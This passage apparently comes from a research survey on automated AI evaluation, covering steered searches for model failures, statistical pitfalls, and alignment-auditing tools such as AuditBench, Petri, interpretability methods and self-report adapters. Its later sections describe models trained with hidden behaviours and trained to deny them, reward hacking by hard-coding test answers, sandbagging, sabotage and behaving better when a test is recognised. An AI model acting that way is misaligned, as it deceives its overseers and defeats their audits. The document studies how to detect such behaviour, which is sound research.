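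### Capabilities that no program can check

For some tasks, a program can check the form of an answer but not its quality. It can count the scenes in a play or confirm that every case cited in a legal argument exists, but it can't decide whether the play is moving or the argument is sound. Tests can show that software gives the right output for the inputs tested, but not whether other engineers could maintain it.

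Other capabilities have outcomes that a computer can't observe quickly enough. It may take months to find out whether a lesson helps a student, a negotiator keeps a partner's trust or a research proposal produces useful results, and these outcomes depend on people. Laboratory work has to be carried out in a laboratory. A simulation can replace some of these tests, but success then shows only what the subject can do in the simulation, which may contain mistakes.

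Facts are easier to check if a reliable record exists. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. A program can settle questions like these by looking up the answers in a table, but not when nobody has recorded the facts or the records disagree.

A prober that uses only hard verifiers will therefore test mathematics, code and puzzles thoroughly but barely test persuasion, teaching and judgement. The people who build the system also decide which programs the prober can use. Gould and colleagues chose code output and Lai and colleagues chose integrals, and no amount of training in either system would have produced a test of the other's task.

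## Searching with feedback from the subject's results

A hard verifier can mark the subject's answers, but the prober still has to choose what to ask next. In repeated sampling, the prober gets the same instructions every time, and its tests differ only because its output is random. In novelty search, it sees an archive of earlier tests and has to propose something different. In steered search, the subject's past scores determine the next tests, which usually target areas where the subject has done badly or where its score is hard to predict.

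Steered search usually finds more failures per test than repeated sampling does. Whether it also finds more kinds of failure depends on what the prober can propose.

### What extra tries can and cannot find

Suppose a prober has a 1 in 10,000 chance of proposing a certain kind of test on each try. The chance that it proposes that kind at least once in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which is 63% after 10,000 tries and 95% after 30,000. A kind with zero probability never appears. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, unless the software excludes the least likely words, but a kind of test with a probability of one in a trillion is still too rare to find in practice.

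Feedback can raise a small probability of finding a kind of test by letting the search keep partial progress. Suppose the kind needs two unusual ideas, and the prober comes up with each one independently once in 100 tries. It will come up with both together once in 10,000 tries. But if the subject does worse on tests that use the first idea alone, a steered search can keep one of those tests and build on it. The prober then needs about 100 tries to reach the first idea and another 100 to add the second. This doesn't work if the subject does worse only when both ideas are present, because it then scores the same on tests with one idea as on tests with neither.

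Steering a search toward known failures also makes it less likely to find other kinds. If a kind of failure turns up on average once in 1,000 exploratory tries, a run of 1,000 such tries has a 63% chance of finding it. If the search instead uses 900 of the 1,000 tries near known failures, only 100 exploratory tries remain, and the chance falls to under 10%.

If the prober never proposes anything near the missing kind, scores alone can't help, and something new has to be added. Outside documents can supply subjects that the prober would never propose. A program can also choose topics at random. If it draws two from a list of 1,000, each of the 499,500 possible pairs is equally likely, including pairs that the prober would never combine on its own. Each pair's chance is small, but feedback can then increase it. Training changes the prober itself, as it did for the integral setter that Lai and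 colleagues trained against a verifier. The subject's answers may also help, since a stronger model's solution can contain an idea that the prober lacked.

*Large Discovery Models* (2026) gives some evidence from a related problem, in which a language model proposes changes to a program that trains another model. Searching harder improved the results, but without the mechanism that adds new options to the search, the results stopped improving at a worse level.

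### Stochastic error ascent, step by step

*Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a steered search for facts that a model gets wrong. The method, stochastic error ascent, draws on 28.8 million paragraphs from 7.1 million Wikipedia pages, too many to test one by one.

1. The system picks 40 paragraphs at random from 13 broad categories.
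2. GPT-4o, the prober, reads each paragraph and writes multiple-choice questions with answers taken from it, including reworded versions. The subject answers 25 questions per paragraph without seeing the text.
3. If the subject gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, the paragraph becomes a "source error". The system takes it out of the pool so that it can't come up again.
4. For each source error, the system looks for the 50 most similar paragraphs. It compares embeddings of page summaries first and then embeddings of the paragraphs on the matching pages. It draws the next 40 paragraphs at random from the results.
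5. The system records which source errors led to which later ones. It stops searching around a source error if the paragraphs that followed from it have an average error rate below one half.
6. It repeats the cycle from step 2 until the budget runs out. The main runs had 20 rounds, or 20,000 questions per subject.

Suppose a subject fails on a paragraph about a regional football final in the 1920s. The next batch will probably include other finals from that period, and if the subject fails on those too, the search will stay on that topic.

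Because the paragraph supplies the answer key, GPT-4o can write questions that it could not answer from memory. In the run where GPT-4o was also the subject, it correctly answered 60.3% of the questions collected, while DeepSeek-V3 correctly answered 68.9% of the same questions. So DeepSeek-V3 was right and GPT-4o was wrong on at least 8.6% of them. Apart from lucky guesses, these are beyond-prober findings, although each concerns only one fact.

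Five students checked 1,000 of the answers against their source paragraphs and found them all correct. Because the students could see the paragraphs, they would not have noticed if a question made sense only to someone who had read the text.

### What the error counts measure

Song and colleagues report that, on an equal budget, their method, stochastic error ascent, found 40.7 times as many knowledge errors as Automated Capability Discovery, the archive loop of Lu and colleagues. This figure averages the ratios for seven subjects, and a few very small counts inflate it. For GPT-4o, the archive loop found three failures and stochastic error ascent found 247, a ratio of 82. Across all seven subjects, the totals were 56 and 1,779, a ratio of about 32.

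The two methods also counted different things. The archive loop counted failed tasks that differed from those already in the archive, while stochastic error ascent counted paragraphs, so two paragraphs about the same football season would count as two errors. Stochastic error ascent also drew on Wikipedia, whereas the archive loop had only what the prober already knew. The ratio therefore shows a large gain in volume, but not how much of it came from feedback.

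The second comparison is with *AutoBencher* (2024), which builds difficult question sets from retrieved pages and uses earlier scores to choose what to try next. On the same number of questions, the average error rate across eight subjects was 0.38 for stochastic error ascent and 0.30 for AutoBencher. The reported 26.7% advantage is the relative difference between those two rates, so it measures how much more often the subjects answered wrongly, not whether they made more kinds of error.

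An experiment without steering gives better evidence about feedback. When Song and colleagues chose every batch at random, the overall error rate barely rose over 20 rounds, whereas with steering it rose steeply and then levelled off. Feedback clearly helped the system find more errors, but the method looks for paragraphs like those the subject has already failed on, so most of the errors it finds will be similar to known ones. New areas of error come mainly from the starting batch, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on it. A model summarized the errors in two groups of subjects and listed trouble with dates and historical order in both.

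AutoBencher comes closer to measuring reach. It counts a question set as novel if the set ranks models differently from existing benchmarks, which suggests that it tests something else. Compared with datasets written by people, its sets had a 27% lower rank correlation with existing benchmarks and were 22% more difficult. Without adaptive search, both advantages shrank but did not disappear, because the system also picks the best candidates at the end. A different ranking does not prove that a set has found a new kind of weakness, since wrong answer keys can also change the ranking.

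### Testing where the result is hardest to predict

*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) uses feedback to predict the subject's scores instead of looking for failures. Its system, ACE, used OpenAI's o4-mini to divide mathematics into ten areas and 78 capabilities and to write 8,529 tasks, about 109 per capability.

ACE places the capabilities on a two-dimensional map, with similar descriptions close together. After testing two capabilities chosen at random, it fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the subject's score at every point on the map and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The uncertainty is small near capabilities already tested and large elsewhere. For example, if the subject has done well on linear equations and factoring, the model will predict a good score on quadratic equations with some confidence,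 so ACE will learn more by testing differential equations. ACE adds each new score to the model and chooses the next capability to test.

Skipping a capability saves about 109 tasks. If ACE could stop after 20 of the 78 capabilities, it would need about 2,200 tasks instead of 8,529, or 74% fewer. Stopping at 20 is a hypothetical example, because Afkanpour and colleagues give no overall figure for savings. Their main experiment compares two rules for choosing the next capability: picking the one with the most uncertain prediction, or picking the one expected to most reduce uncertainty across the whole map. Both rules reduced prediction errors at a similar pace, and the second reduced the model's uncertainty faster. The experiment doesn't show how many tasks either rule saves compared with choosing capabilities at random.

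ACE could not have found a new kind of capability in these experiments because its list of 78 was fixed. Afkanpour and colleagues leave adding capabilities during the search to future work. ACE may also miss weaknesses in capabilities that are on the list. It assumes that scores change smoothly across the map, so it gives low priority to testing a capability surrounded by others on which the subject did well. An isolated gap, like GPT-4o's failure on a four-step sum, could easily occur in such a capability.

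### Feeding failed tasks back to the generator

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) steers a prober by showing it tasks that current models have failed. The benchmark places a few simulated agents in a household, where they have to coordinate although each knows different things and can send only a few messages. In one failed run, an agent knew which cabinet a picture frame belonged on but worked on other things for 15 turns before telling its partner. By then the partner had put the frame on the wrong cabinet.

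An AI coding agent writes each task with example tasks from the existing pool in view. For the standard set, 80% of the examples were tasks that GPT-5.4, a Claude Sonnet model or DeepSeek-v3.2 had failed, and for the hard set, 90% were. Programs check the new task's formal goal, two language models judge its quality, and a trial run confirms that agents can complete it when they share all their information. Accepted tasks join the pool, so later rounds start from harder examples.

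The table shows the average share of attempts in which each model completed the task, and its accuracy on direct questions about what the other agents knew. The last three models had some missing attempts, which were counted as failures.

| Model | Completed, standard | Completed, hard | Direct questions, standard | Direct questions, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 4.2% | 27.5% | 42.5% |
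| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 6.7% | 27.5% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 3.3% | 17.5% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 5.0% | 34.2% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 3.3% | 21.7% | 31.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.0% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 36.7% |

Some of the tasks' difficulty comes from selection, because the system accepted only tasks that a target model failed under normal conditions. But scores fell the most for the Gemini models, which were not among the three models that supplied the failed examples. The difficulty is therefore not just a result of quirks in those three models.

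No model completed any hard task in all three attempts, but this adds little information beyond the average success rates. A model that succeeds 6.7% of the time would succeed in all three attempts on about one task in 3,300, and the percentages are consistent with only 40 tasks per set.

The evidence suggests that the search found harder cases of a known weakness. The coding agent could choose from six kinds of obstacle. All 300 tasks restrict which rooms agents can enter and how many messages they can send, while only nine include a control that works in reverse and five include objects whose states mirror each other. In a sample of 40 failures, 37 were breakdowns in sharing or using knowledge, which the benchmark was designed to test. Without example tasks, the coding agent wrote simpler tasks, and only about half were accepted. This shows that examples help, but not that failed examples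 help more than others.

### Search budget against distinct findings

Most studies of steered search count failures, not kinds of failure. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that answer questions about meeting transcripts. A planning model receives the results so far and chooses which mental operations to test next, such as recalling who said something or listing every decision. Another model writes the questions, and a third grades the answers without being told why each question was asked.

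In the steered search, 7.1% of the 200 questions per run exposed a failure, compared with 2.9% when the operations were chosen at random and 4.5% when a model wrote all 200 questions at once. The advantage over random search came from feedback, because the two did equally well in the first round, but by the fifteenth the steered search found 3.5 times as many failures.

The planner also receives a score for each operation that balances past failures against lack of testing:

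score = failure rate + √(ln N / k),

where N is the number of questions so far and k is the number that tested this operation. The failure rate gives half credit for near misses. After 100 questions, an operation tested 25 times with an 8% failure rate scores 0.51, while one tested four times with no failures scores 1.07. When failures are this rare, the second term dominates and the score mostly favours neglected operations. This may be why removing it lowered the share of failures only slightly, to 6.2%, a difference that could be chance.

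Khairy and colleagues sorted 1,049 failures from the larger runs into eight categories, three of which contained over 60% of the failures. They don't compare how many categories steered and random search reached, so the result shows only that steered search found more failures.

In *ProbeLLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) count groups of failures. Their search divides its budget between questions on new topics and close variants of earlier questions. For four subjects, it found 10 to 19 clusters of failures, compared with two to six from existing benchmarks. For Llama-3.1-8B, the clusters held about 240 failures in both cases, so a larger number of failures doesn't explain the difference. But the clustering program looks for dense groups, and writing close variants of a question creates them. The program also left 32% to 51% of each subject's failures outside any cluster, including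 any kind of failure found only once. The benchmark comparison doesn't show what an unsteered search would have found on the same budget.

When the set of possible tests is fixed, steering can only change the order in which a search finds failures, so it makes no difference once every test has been run. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) shows the advantage shrinking in a collection of 824 trials. After 50 trials, the best steered method had found 3.46 times as many failures, weighted by impact, as an even spread. After 700, the steered methods had found nearly all of them, and the even spread had found 81–82%.

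*Where World Models Break* (2026) searched a fixed grid of 12,016 inputs for severe errors in models that predict how an environment will change. With 64 queries, random search found an error above the chosen threshold in 10.9% of runs, and the best steered search did so in 54.7%. If every random query has the same chance of success, random search would need about 440 queries to match that rate. Using six-sevenths fewer queries is valuable when the number of queries is limited, but both methods could find the errors.

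Steering a search by past results can also fail. *Failing to Explore* (2026) found that language models given a search budget explored only briefly, then kept to the options that had looked good early. *CADAQUES* (2026) used automated searches to locate a critical temperature in a physics simulation. A noisy measurement sometimes produced a false peak, and the search then concentrated around it. One steered strategy failed in five of ten runs, while random search failed in one. Evaluators can limit this risk by reserving part of the budget for tests that ignore past scores.

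### False discoveries and how to remove them

A search for failures also picks up tasks that the subject failed by chance. A subject that passes a task half the time will fail it five times in a row with probability (1/2)⁵, or 3.1%. If a prober writes 1,000 such tasks and runs each five times, about 31 will look like consistent failures. If there are also 50 tasks that the subject fails every time, the prober will report about 81 consistent failures, and 38% of them will be false. A steered search makes this worse, because the prober then writes more tests around each false one.

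Repeating the five attempts on only those 81 tasks takes about 405 attempts, compared with 5,250 in the original search. On average, one of the 31 false failures will remain. But repeating the same task can't reveal a wrong answer key or show whether the weakness extends beyond that task. Fresh instances address both problems. For example, if the subject seems unable to add numbers in base 7, a program can generate 100 new sums and calculate their answers.

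For the same reason, a prober needs to check scores with fresh tests. Suppose a subject has a true pass rate of 70% on each of 100 skills, and a prober tests each skill with ten tasks. About five skills will score 40% or lower by chance, and a report on the subject's weakest skills would wrongly list them.

In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) tested how well models can edit small neural networks directly, making the tasks harder until GPT-6 Astra's pass rate fell. To compare other models, they took ten tasks and chose from each the three instances on which Astra had done worst. Astra's pass rate was 43% on these instances but 59% on all the scored instances of the same tasks. Its successor passed 97% of the chosen instances. They did not rerun Astra, and they note that part of the apparent gain is regression to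 the mean, the tendency of unusually bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the same bias when developers tune a prompt on a set of questions and then report the best prompt's score on those questions. The usual remedy is to set some questions aside and never use them to guide the search. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested this in systems that repeatedly keep the best-scoring instructions. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the bias and cut the typical error in the measured improvement from 15.5 to 5.7 percentage points, while adding a tenth to the cost. That error was still as large as a typical improvement, and detecting a change of a few points would take several hundred questions.

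A steered run selects tests that the subject is predicted to fail, so the share of failures does not estimate how often the subject fails in general. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, recommends recording every selection and stating how the final score accounts for it. If the system also records how likely it was to choose each test, evaluators can give more weight to results from tests it was unlikely to choose. A few very large weights can make the estimate unstable, and no weight can correct for tests that the system had no chance of choosing.

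## Giving the prober investigation tools and helper models

A steered search uses only the subject's answers to its tests, but evaluators often have other ways to study the subject. They may be able to sample it in ways that ordinary users can't, have other models hold hundreds of conversations with it, or read its internal activity. These tools give a prober more chances to draw out unusual behaviour and more evidence for interpreting it. Most of the research so far tests whether a prober can find a hidden habit, not a hidden skill.

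### What each kind of tool adds

In ordinary chat the subject always writes as an assistant, a role in which developers train models to refuse or deny things. Some tools change how the subject produces text by letting the prober choose the opening words of a reply, have the subject write the user's next message, or have it continue a plain document.

A helper model can write the inputs. The prober gives a short hint, the helper writes up to 100 varied inputs, and the scaffold sends them all to the subject and returns the results.

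An auditing agent can hold whole conversations with the subject on the prober's behalf. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, a model acts out scenarios with the subject based on short descriptions called seed instructions. Petri then picks out the most interesting transcripts, and the prober can read summaries of the conversations.

Interpretability tools work with the subject's activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes as it processes text. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into labelled features, such as "AI governance". Activation oracles are models trained to describe activations in words. Steering changes the activations, for example to push the subject towards honesty. All these tools need access to the subject's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

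### Looking for planted behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) compared 12 tools on subjects whose hidden behaviours they knew. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each to have one of 14 behaviours. For example, some versions always flatter the user, some give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, and some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions.

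The researchers planted each behaviour by training subjects either on conversations that display it or on fictional documents that describe it. They also trained the subjects not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method had the subject imitate evasive replies, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. With 14 behaviours, this gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 subjects.

The prober, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then listed ten guesses. Another model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the prober 16 times on every subject with each tool and 16 times with chat alone, for 896 runs per setting.

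| Added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Plain sampling tools, with the prober writing every input | 34.5–35.0% |
| Helper writes the start of documents for the subject to continue | 58.0% |
| Helper writes conversations, and the subject writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Helper writes questions and the opening words of the replies | 51.6% |
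| Summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The scaffold improved results by having the helper write many varied inputs at once. The helper was also Claude Haiku 4.5, so the gain didn't come from a more capable model. The same sampling methods made no difference when the prober had to write every input itself.

The comparison favours the helper, though. The limit of 25,000 tokens excluded tool outputs, so the prober could read the subject's replies to 100 prompts without using up any of its limit. Part of the 22.5-point gain may therefore come from seeing more of the subject's behaviour. A chat-only prober with a higher limit could also see more. The 56 subjects also include 12 that the researchers used while developing the tools.

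For some behaviours, the right tool took the prober from rarely succeeding to succeeding almost every time. One subject, trained on documents, was sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific laws came up. The prober found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in 15 of 16 with documents written by a helper model. If one in 16 is the true rate, a chat-only prober would need about 43 runs to have the same chance of finding the behaviour at least once as a single run with the documents. Somebody would then have to pick out the right answer from the 430 guesses those runs produced.

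A tool can give the prober an idea it lacks, as happened with the subjects that praised Anthropic researchers. With chat alone, the prober rarely found this behaviour, because the subjects acted normally unless the user had a link to Anthropic. When a tool had the subjects write the user's messages, they wrote as users who claimed such a link, and the prober followed up on it. With this tool, the prober found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained subject and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one, when the subjects had the milder training against confessing. None of the interpretability tools helped with this behaviour.

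### Why good evidence goes unused

Several tools produced useful evidence without making the prober more successful, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. To measure it, they also ran each tool outside an investigation. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a tool's output in a single prompt and made ten guesses at the planted behaviour. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told the behaviour and judged whether individual outputs pointed to it. The second test may exaggerate the gap, since hints are easier to recognise for a judge that knows the answer.

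One of the three causes the researchers give is that the prober didn't use its tools enough. It never called the plain document continuation tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Sheshadri and colleagues write in their blog post on the benchmark that even when a tool was producing useful evidence, the prober often called it only five to ten times before going back to ordinary chat. It also used some tools badly. When it could choose the opening words of the subject's reply, it often chose words the subject would probably have written anyway.

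Another cause is noise. Subjects steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the prober then investigated. Probers that read Petri's summaries questioned the subject only about a third as often as chat-only probers. Half of these probers used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that chat-only probers almost never raised. On document-trained subjects with the milder training against confessing, Petri lowered the success rate by 5 points and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

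The last cause is that the prober can see the right evidence and still not form the right hypothesis. One subject cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the tests' expected answers. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the prober kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries described a subject that grew more enthusiastic over the course of a conversation. The prober read this as flattery and missed the planted behaviour.

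A scaffold can solve the first problem by running the tool automatically, and filtering can reduce the noise. But forming the right hypothesis still depends on how well the prober interprets the results, so a weaker prober may gain less from the same evidence.

### A lower average with different discoveries

Petri's summaries lowered the prober's overall success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%, but the effect varied by behaviour. The prober had 64 runs for each behaviour, 16 on each of four subjects. With Petri, it found the habit of deferring to users who are wrong in 41 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. It found the habit of withholding information that might help users harm animals in 37 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone.

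A tool that does worse on average can therefore still be worth adding to a second run. Suppose an evaluator can do only two runs, and all four subjects with a given behaviour are equally hard. Two chat-only runs would find the deferring habit 46% of the time and the animal-welfare habit almost always, for an average of 1.46 of the two behaviours. One chat-only run and one with Petri would find them 74% and 97% of the time, for an average of 1.71.

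That figure covers only the two behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues singled out, and the gain may not extend to the other 12. It also doesn't account for Petri's roughly 318 conversations with each subject. The chat-only prober could already find the deferring habit, and did so in 17 runs, but Petri made finding it much more likely.

Petri's limited choice of scenarios explains some of its weakness. The researchers used the first version with its 106 default seed instructions, many of which give the subject a chance to commit high-stakes sabotage. The instructions weren't designed to bring out flattery or enthusiasm. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seed instructions, for a total of 181. A wider library might raise the average, but people wrote the new scenarios, so any improvement would be partly due to their work.

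The second version also uses a helper model to make the tests more realistic, because a subject that recognises a test may behave better than it normally would. The helper checks each message from the prober and asks for a rewrite if the message seems implausible. Together, this check and more realistic seed instructions led to a median 47.3% drop in signs that Claude models had recognised the test. However, some subjects overlooked the opportunities for misbehaviour once these were less obvious.

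### Reading activations and self-reports

The interpretability tools in AuditBench helped mainly with the easiest subjects. On document-trained subjects with the milder training against confessing, the success rate averaged 46.9% across the five tools, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. The tools made almost no difference on conversation-trained subjects with the same milder training against confessing. With the stronger version of that training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 points for document-trained subjects and 3.8 points for conversation-trained ones.

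Honesty steering seems to have done poorly because of how the researchers built the tool. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a new version on the document-trained subjects. Probers found the hidden behaviour about 83% to 91% of the time with the new tool, 35% to 39% with the original, and 42% to 44% with no steering. The paper attributes the improvement to a better steering method and better examples for working out which direction in the activations corresponds to honesty.

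In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built a tool that turns activations into readable text. One copy of the subject describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The researchers train the two copies together to bring the reconstruction closer to the original. The descriptions can contain false details, but a claim that recurs at several nearby points in a text is more likely to be true.

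Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested the tool on a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. All the habits came from one hidden motive to exploit known errors in the reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. The prober, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found this motive 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it. It could not see the variant's training data in either case.

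The tool didn't significantly increase the number of habits the prober found. It mainly helped the prober connect a habit it had already noticed to the motive behind it, a benefit that counting habits would not have shown.

Probers that could search the training data did better with only the early training text, which contained documents about the reward model's errors, than with the data from every stage of training. Those with all the data mostly searched the later stages, apparently because they expected the problem to have started there. This is another example of the tool-to-agent gap, since both groups had access to the documents.

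Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on that makes a model describe its own behaviour. They trained it on hundreds of models with known behaviours, all made from one base model, and then attached it to subjects that weren't used in the training. With this tool, the usual prober succeeded 59% of the time on AuditBench, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best interpretability tool. These results are from an earlier version of AuditBench, before Sheshadri and colleagues corrected an error in some subjects' training data.

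Self-reports are promising for weak probers because they draw on the subject's own abilities, so a prober's tool could improve along with its subject. The share of correct reports rose from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. But these results came from models with behaviours like those used to train the add-on. The add-on is also less useful when the planted behaviour was in the base model before the add-on was trained. In two cases, this reduced correct reports from 22–26% to 8–10%.

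### Merging several investigations

A prober that settles on a wrong idea early can waste the rest of its run. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported this problem in an agent that used chat, data analysis and interpretability tools to look for a model's hidden goal. A single investigation succeeded 13% of the time. Running many in parallel, with an outer loop to combine their findings, raised the success rate to 42%.

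Repetition alone could account for a gain of this size. If each investigation has an independent 13% chance of success, at least one will succeed 43% of the time with four investigations and 75% of the time with ten. Recognising the right report among the wrong ones is the difficult part, so the quality of the merging step matters as much as the number of runs. The researchers also used the same hidden-goal test to develop the agent, so the agent may do less well on a new test.

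Running more copies of one prober helps when the runs make different mistakes, but it does little about a mistake they all share, such as looking for the cause of a problem in the wrong stage of training. Merging their findings therefore makes evaluators more likely to find what a single run finds only occasionally, but adds little that no single run would find.

Another of Anthropic's agents holds hundreds of conversations in parallel from the start. It brought out seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many other transcripts that looked concerning, and a person had to read them to decide which ones mattered.

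### Harder subjects and unplanted behaviour

In AuditBench, the large gains came almost entirely from document-trained subjects. With helper-written documents, the prober succeeded on 86.6% of runs when these subjects had the milder training against confessing and on 82.6% when they had the stronger training. The overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% for conversation-trained subjects. Asking a model to continue a document probably works so well because the researchers used documents to plant the behaviour.

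The hardest subjects were those that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confessing. The prober succeeded on 22.2% of runs with them across all settings. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which subjects most resemble a newly built model with an unplanned fault, so an evaluator can't assume that the larger gains will carry over.

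Concealment makes auditing much harder. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues found that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that sabotaged openly and flagged neither of two harmless ones. By contrast, in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Petri and five other techniques failed to detect a narrow loyalty when the auditor didn't know whom the model favoured.

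Planted behaviours have other drawbacks. A prober can't find a behaviour that the training failed to produce, and *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) found that only seven of 13 smaller AuditBench models clearly showed theirs. A model counted only if it showed the behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts and clearly more often than an unmodified model. The check didn't cover the Llama subjects in the main experiment. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also notes that it's unclear whether gains measured on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

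The scoring also makes success easier than it would be in a real investigation, because a run succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right. Evaluators of a new model would have no list of planted behaviours to check the guesses against, so they would have to test all ten before reporting any as a finding.

Most of the planted behaviours are also propensities (things a model tends to do) rather than capabilities. A prober can recognise flattery without being able to do anything difficult. AuditBench doesn't test whether tools help a prober make beyond-prober findings. Helper-written prompts could produce a wider range of difficult tasks, but the prober would still need a reliable way to mark the answers.

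The closest evidence about capabilities comes from studying sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. Shenoy and colleagues applied their self-report tool to two models that other researchers had trained to sandbag, and that ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify reliably. The models reported behaviour resembling sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for similar models that didn't sandbag. The reports didn't describe the specific behaviours correctly, but an evaluator could still treat them as a warning that a failed test may understate what the subject can do.

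### Tests with weaker probers

None of these experiments shows what tools do for a prober that is clearly weaker than its subject. Claude Haiku 4.5 is newer than Llama 3.3 70B and wasn't clearly weaker, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was far stronger than the Haiku 3.5 variant it investigated. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), the more capable of the nine auditing models tended to detect and diagnose sabotage better, but the study doesn't establish that capability was the cause.

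*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) varied the size of the prober in conversations that test safety. The probers and judges ranged from 4 to 122 billion parameters, with GPT-5 as a stronger reference. Probers that were too weak didn't press the subject hard enough to bring out unsafe behaviour. GPT-5 drove even the safer subjects' scores so low that the differences between subjects disappeared, which is a drawback for comparing models but not for finding failures.

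The smallest judge also missed serious problems, giving a low severity or a pass to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 had rated critical or high. Judges with 35 or 122 billion parameters did so in about 10% of those cases. But the main design paired each subject only with probers and judges at least as capable as itself, because the researchers assumed that weaker ones would be unreliable. The study therefore gives little evidence about how much a weaker prober can find, or how far tools can make up for its weakness.

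An evaluator could find out by repeating AuditBench with progressively smaller probers, testing each with chat alone and with a helper of its own size. The weakest probers may gain the most if the helper mainly makes up for their trying too few varied inputs, but they will gain the least if success depends mainly on interpreting the replies. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the third version of Petri lets researchers adjust the auditing model and the subject independently, which would suit a similar test.

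## Pooling probers from different model families

Running more copies of one prober does little to correct mistakes that all the copies make. A pool combines findings from different probers, usually from different developers, in the hope that their different training will give each some ideas the others lack. The probers don't all have to be strong, since even the weaker setters in Gould and colleagues' tournament wrote questions that distinguished between models stronger than themselves.

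Whether a pool of probers finds more than a single prober depends on how much its members' findings overlap. Nearly all the evidence comes from models answering questions rather than writing tests for one another, so it applies only indirectly to probing.

### Building a pool

A prober that finds many kinds on its own may add few new ones to a pool. Suppose prober A finds 60 kinds, B finds 50 and C finds 30. If A has already found 40 of B's kinds but only 5 of C's, B adds 10 new kinds and C adds 25. C is the better second member, although it finds the fewest on its own. Evaluators can build a pool this way in five steps.

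1. Run every candidate on an older subject with the same small budget, and have one checker mark all the findings.
2. Start with the prober that finds the most kinds. Then keep adding the candidate that contributes the most kinds the pool lacks, until another member is no longer worth its cost.
3. Fix a total budget for the new subject and split it among the members.
4. Merge duplicates across members, using one rule for sorting findings into kinds.
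5. Give the best single member the whole budget in a separate run, and compare the numbers of valid kinds.

The second step won't always find the best pool, but there is a limit to how badly it can do. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) proves this for a closely related problem, choosing models to cover the questions that one fixed model gets wrong. Adding the most useful model each time covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best set of the same size would cover. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that any given model can add less as the pool grows.

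The paper also recommends using one dataset to choose the members and another to measure their benefit, so that lucky results in the trial don't inflate the measured gain.

The fifth step separates the effect of variety from that of a larger budget.

Probers can work separately or share an archive. A shared archive helps them avoid duplicating tests and build on one another's ideas, but evaluators then lose the separate searches that capture–recapture requires.

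### Replacing GPT-4o with Claude

Lu and colleagues came closest to a test with real probers when they changed the prober. With GPT-4o as the subject, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 2,873 accepted tasks in 46 clusters, while GPT-4o produced 1,330 in 25. The number of tasks seems to depend much more on the prober than on the subject, since GPT-4o produced only 5% more tasks (1,395) when it probed Llama3-8B instead of itself.

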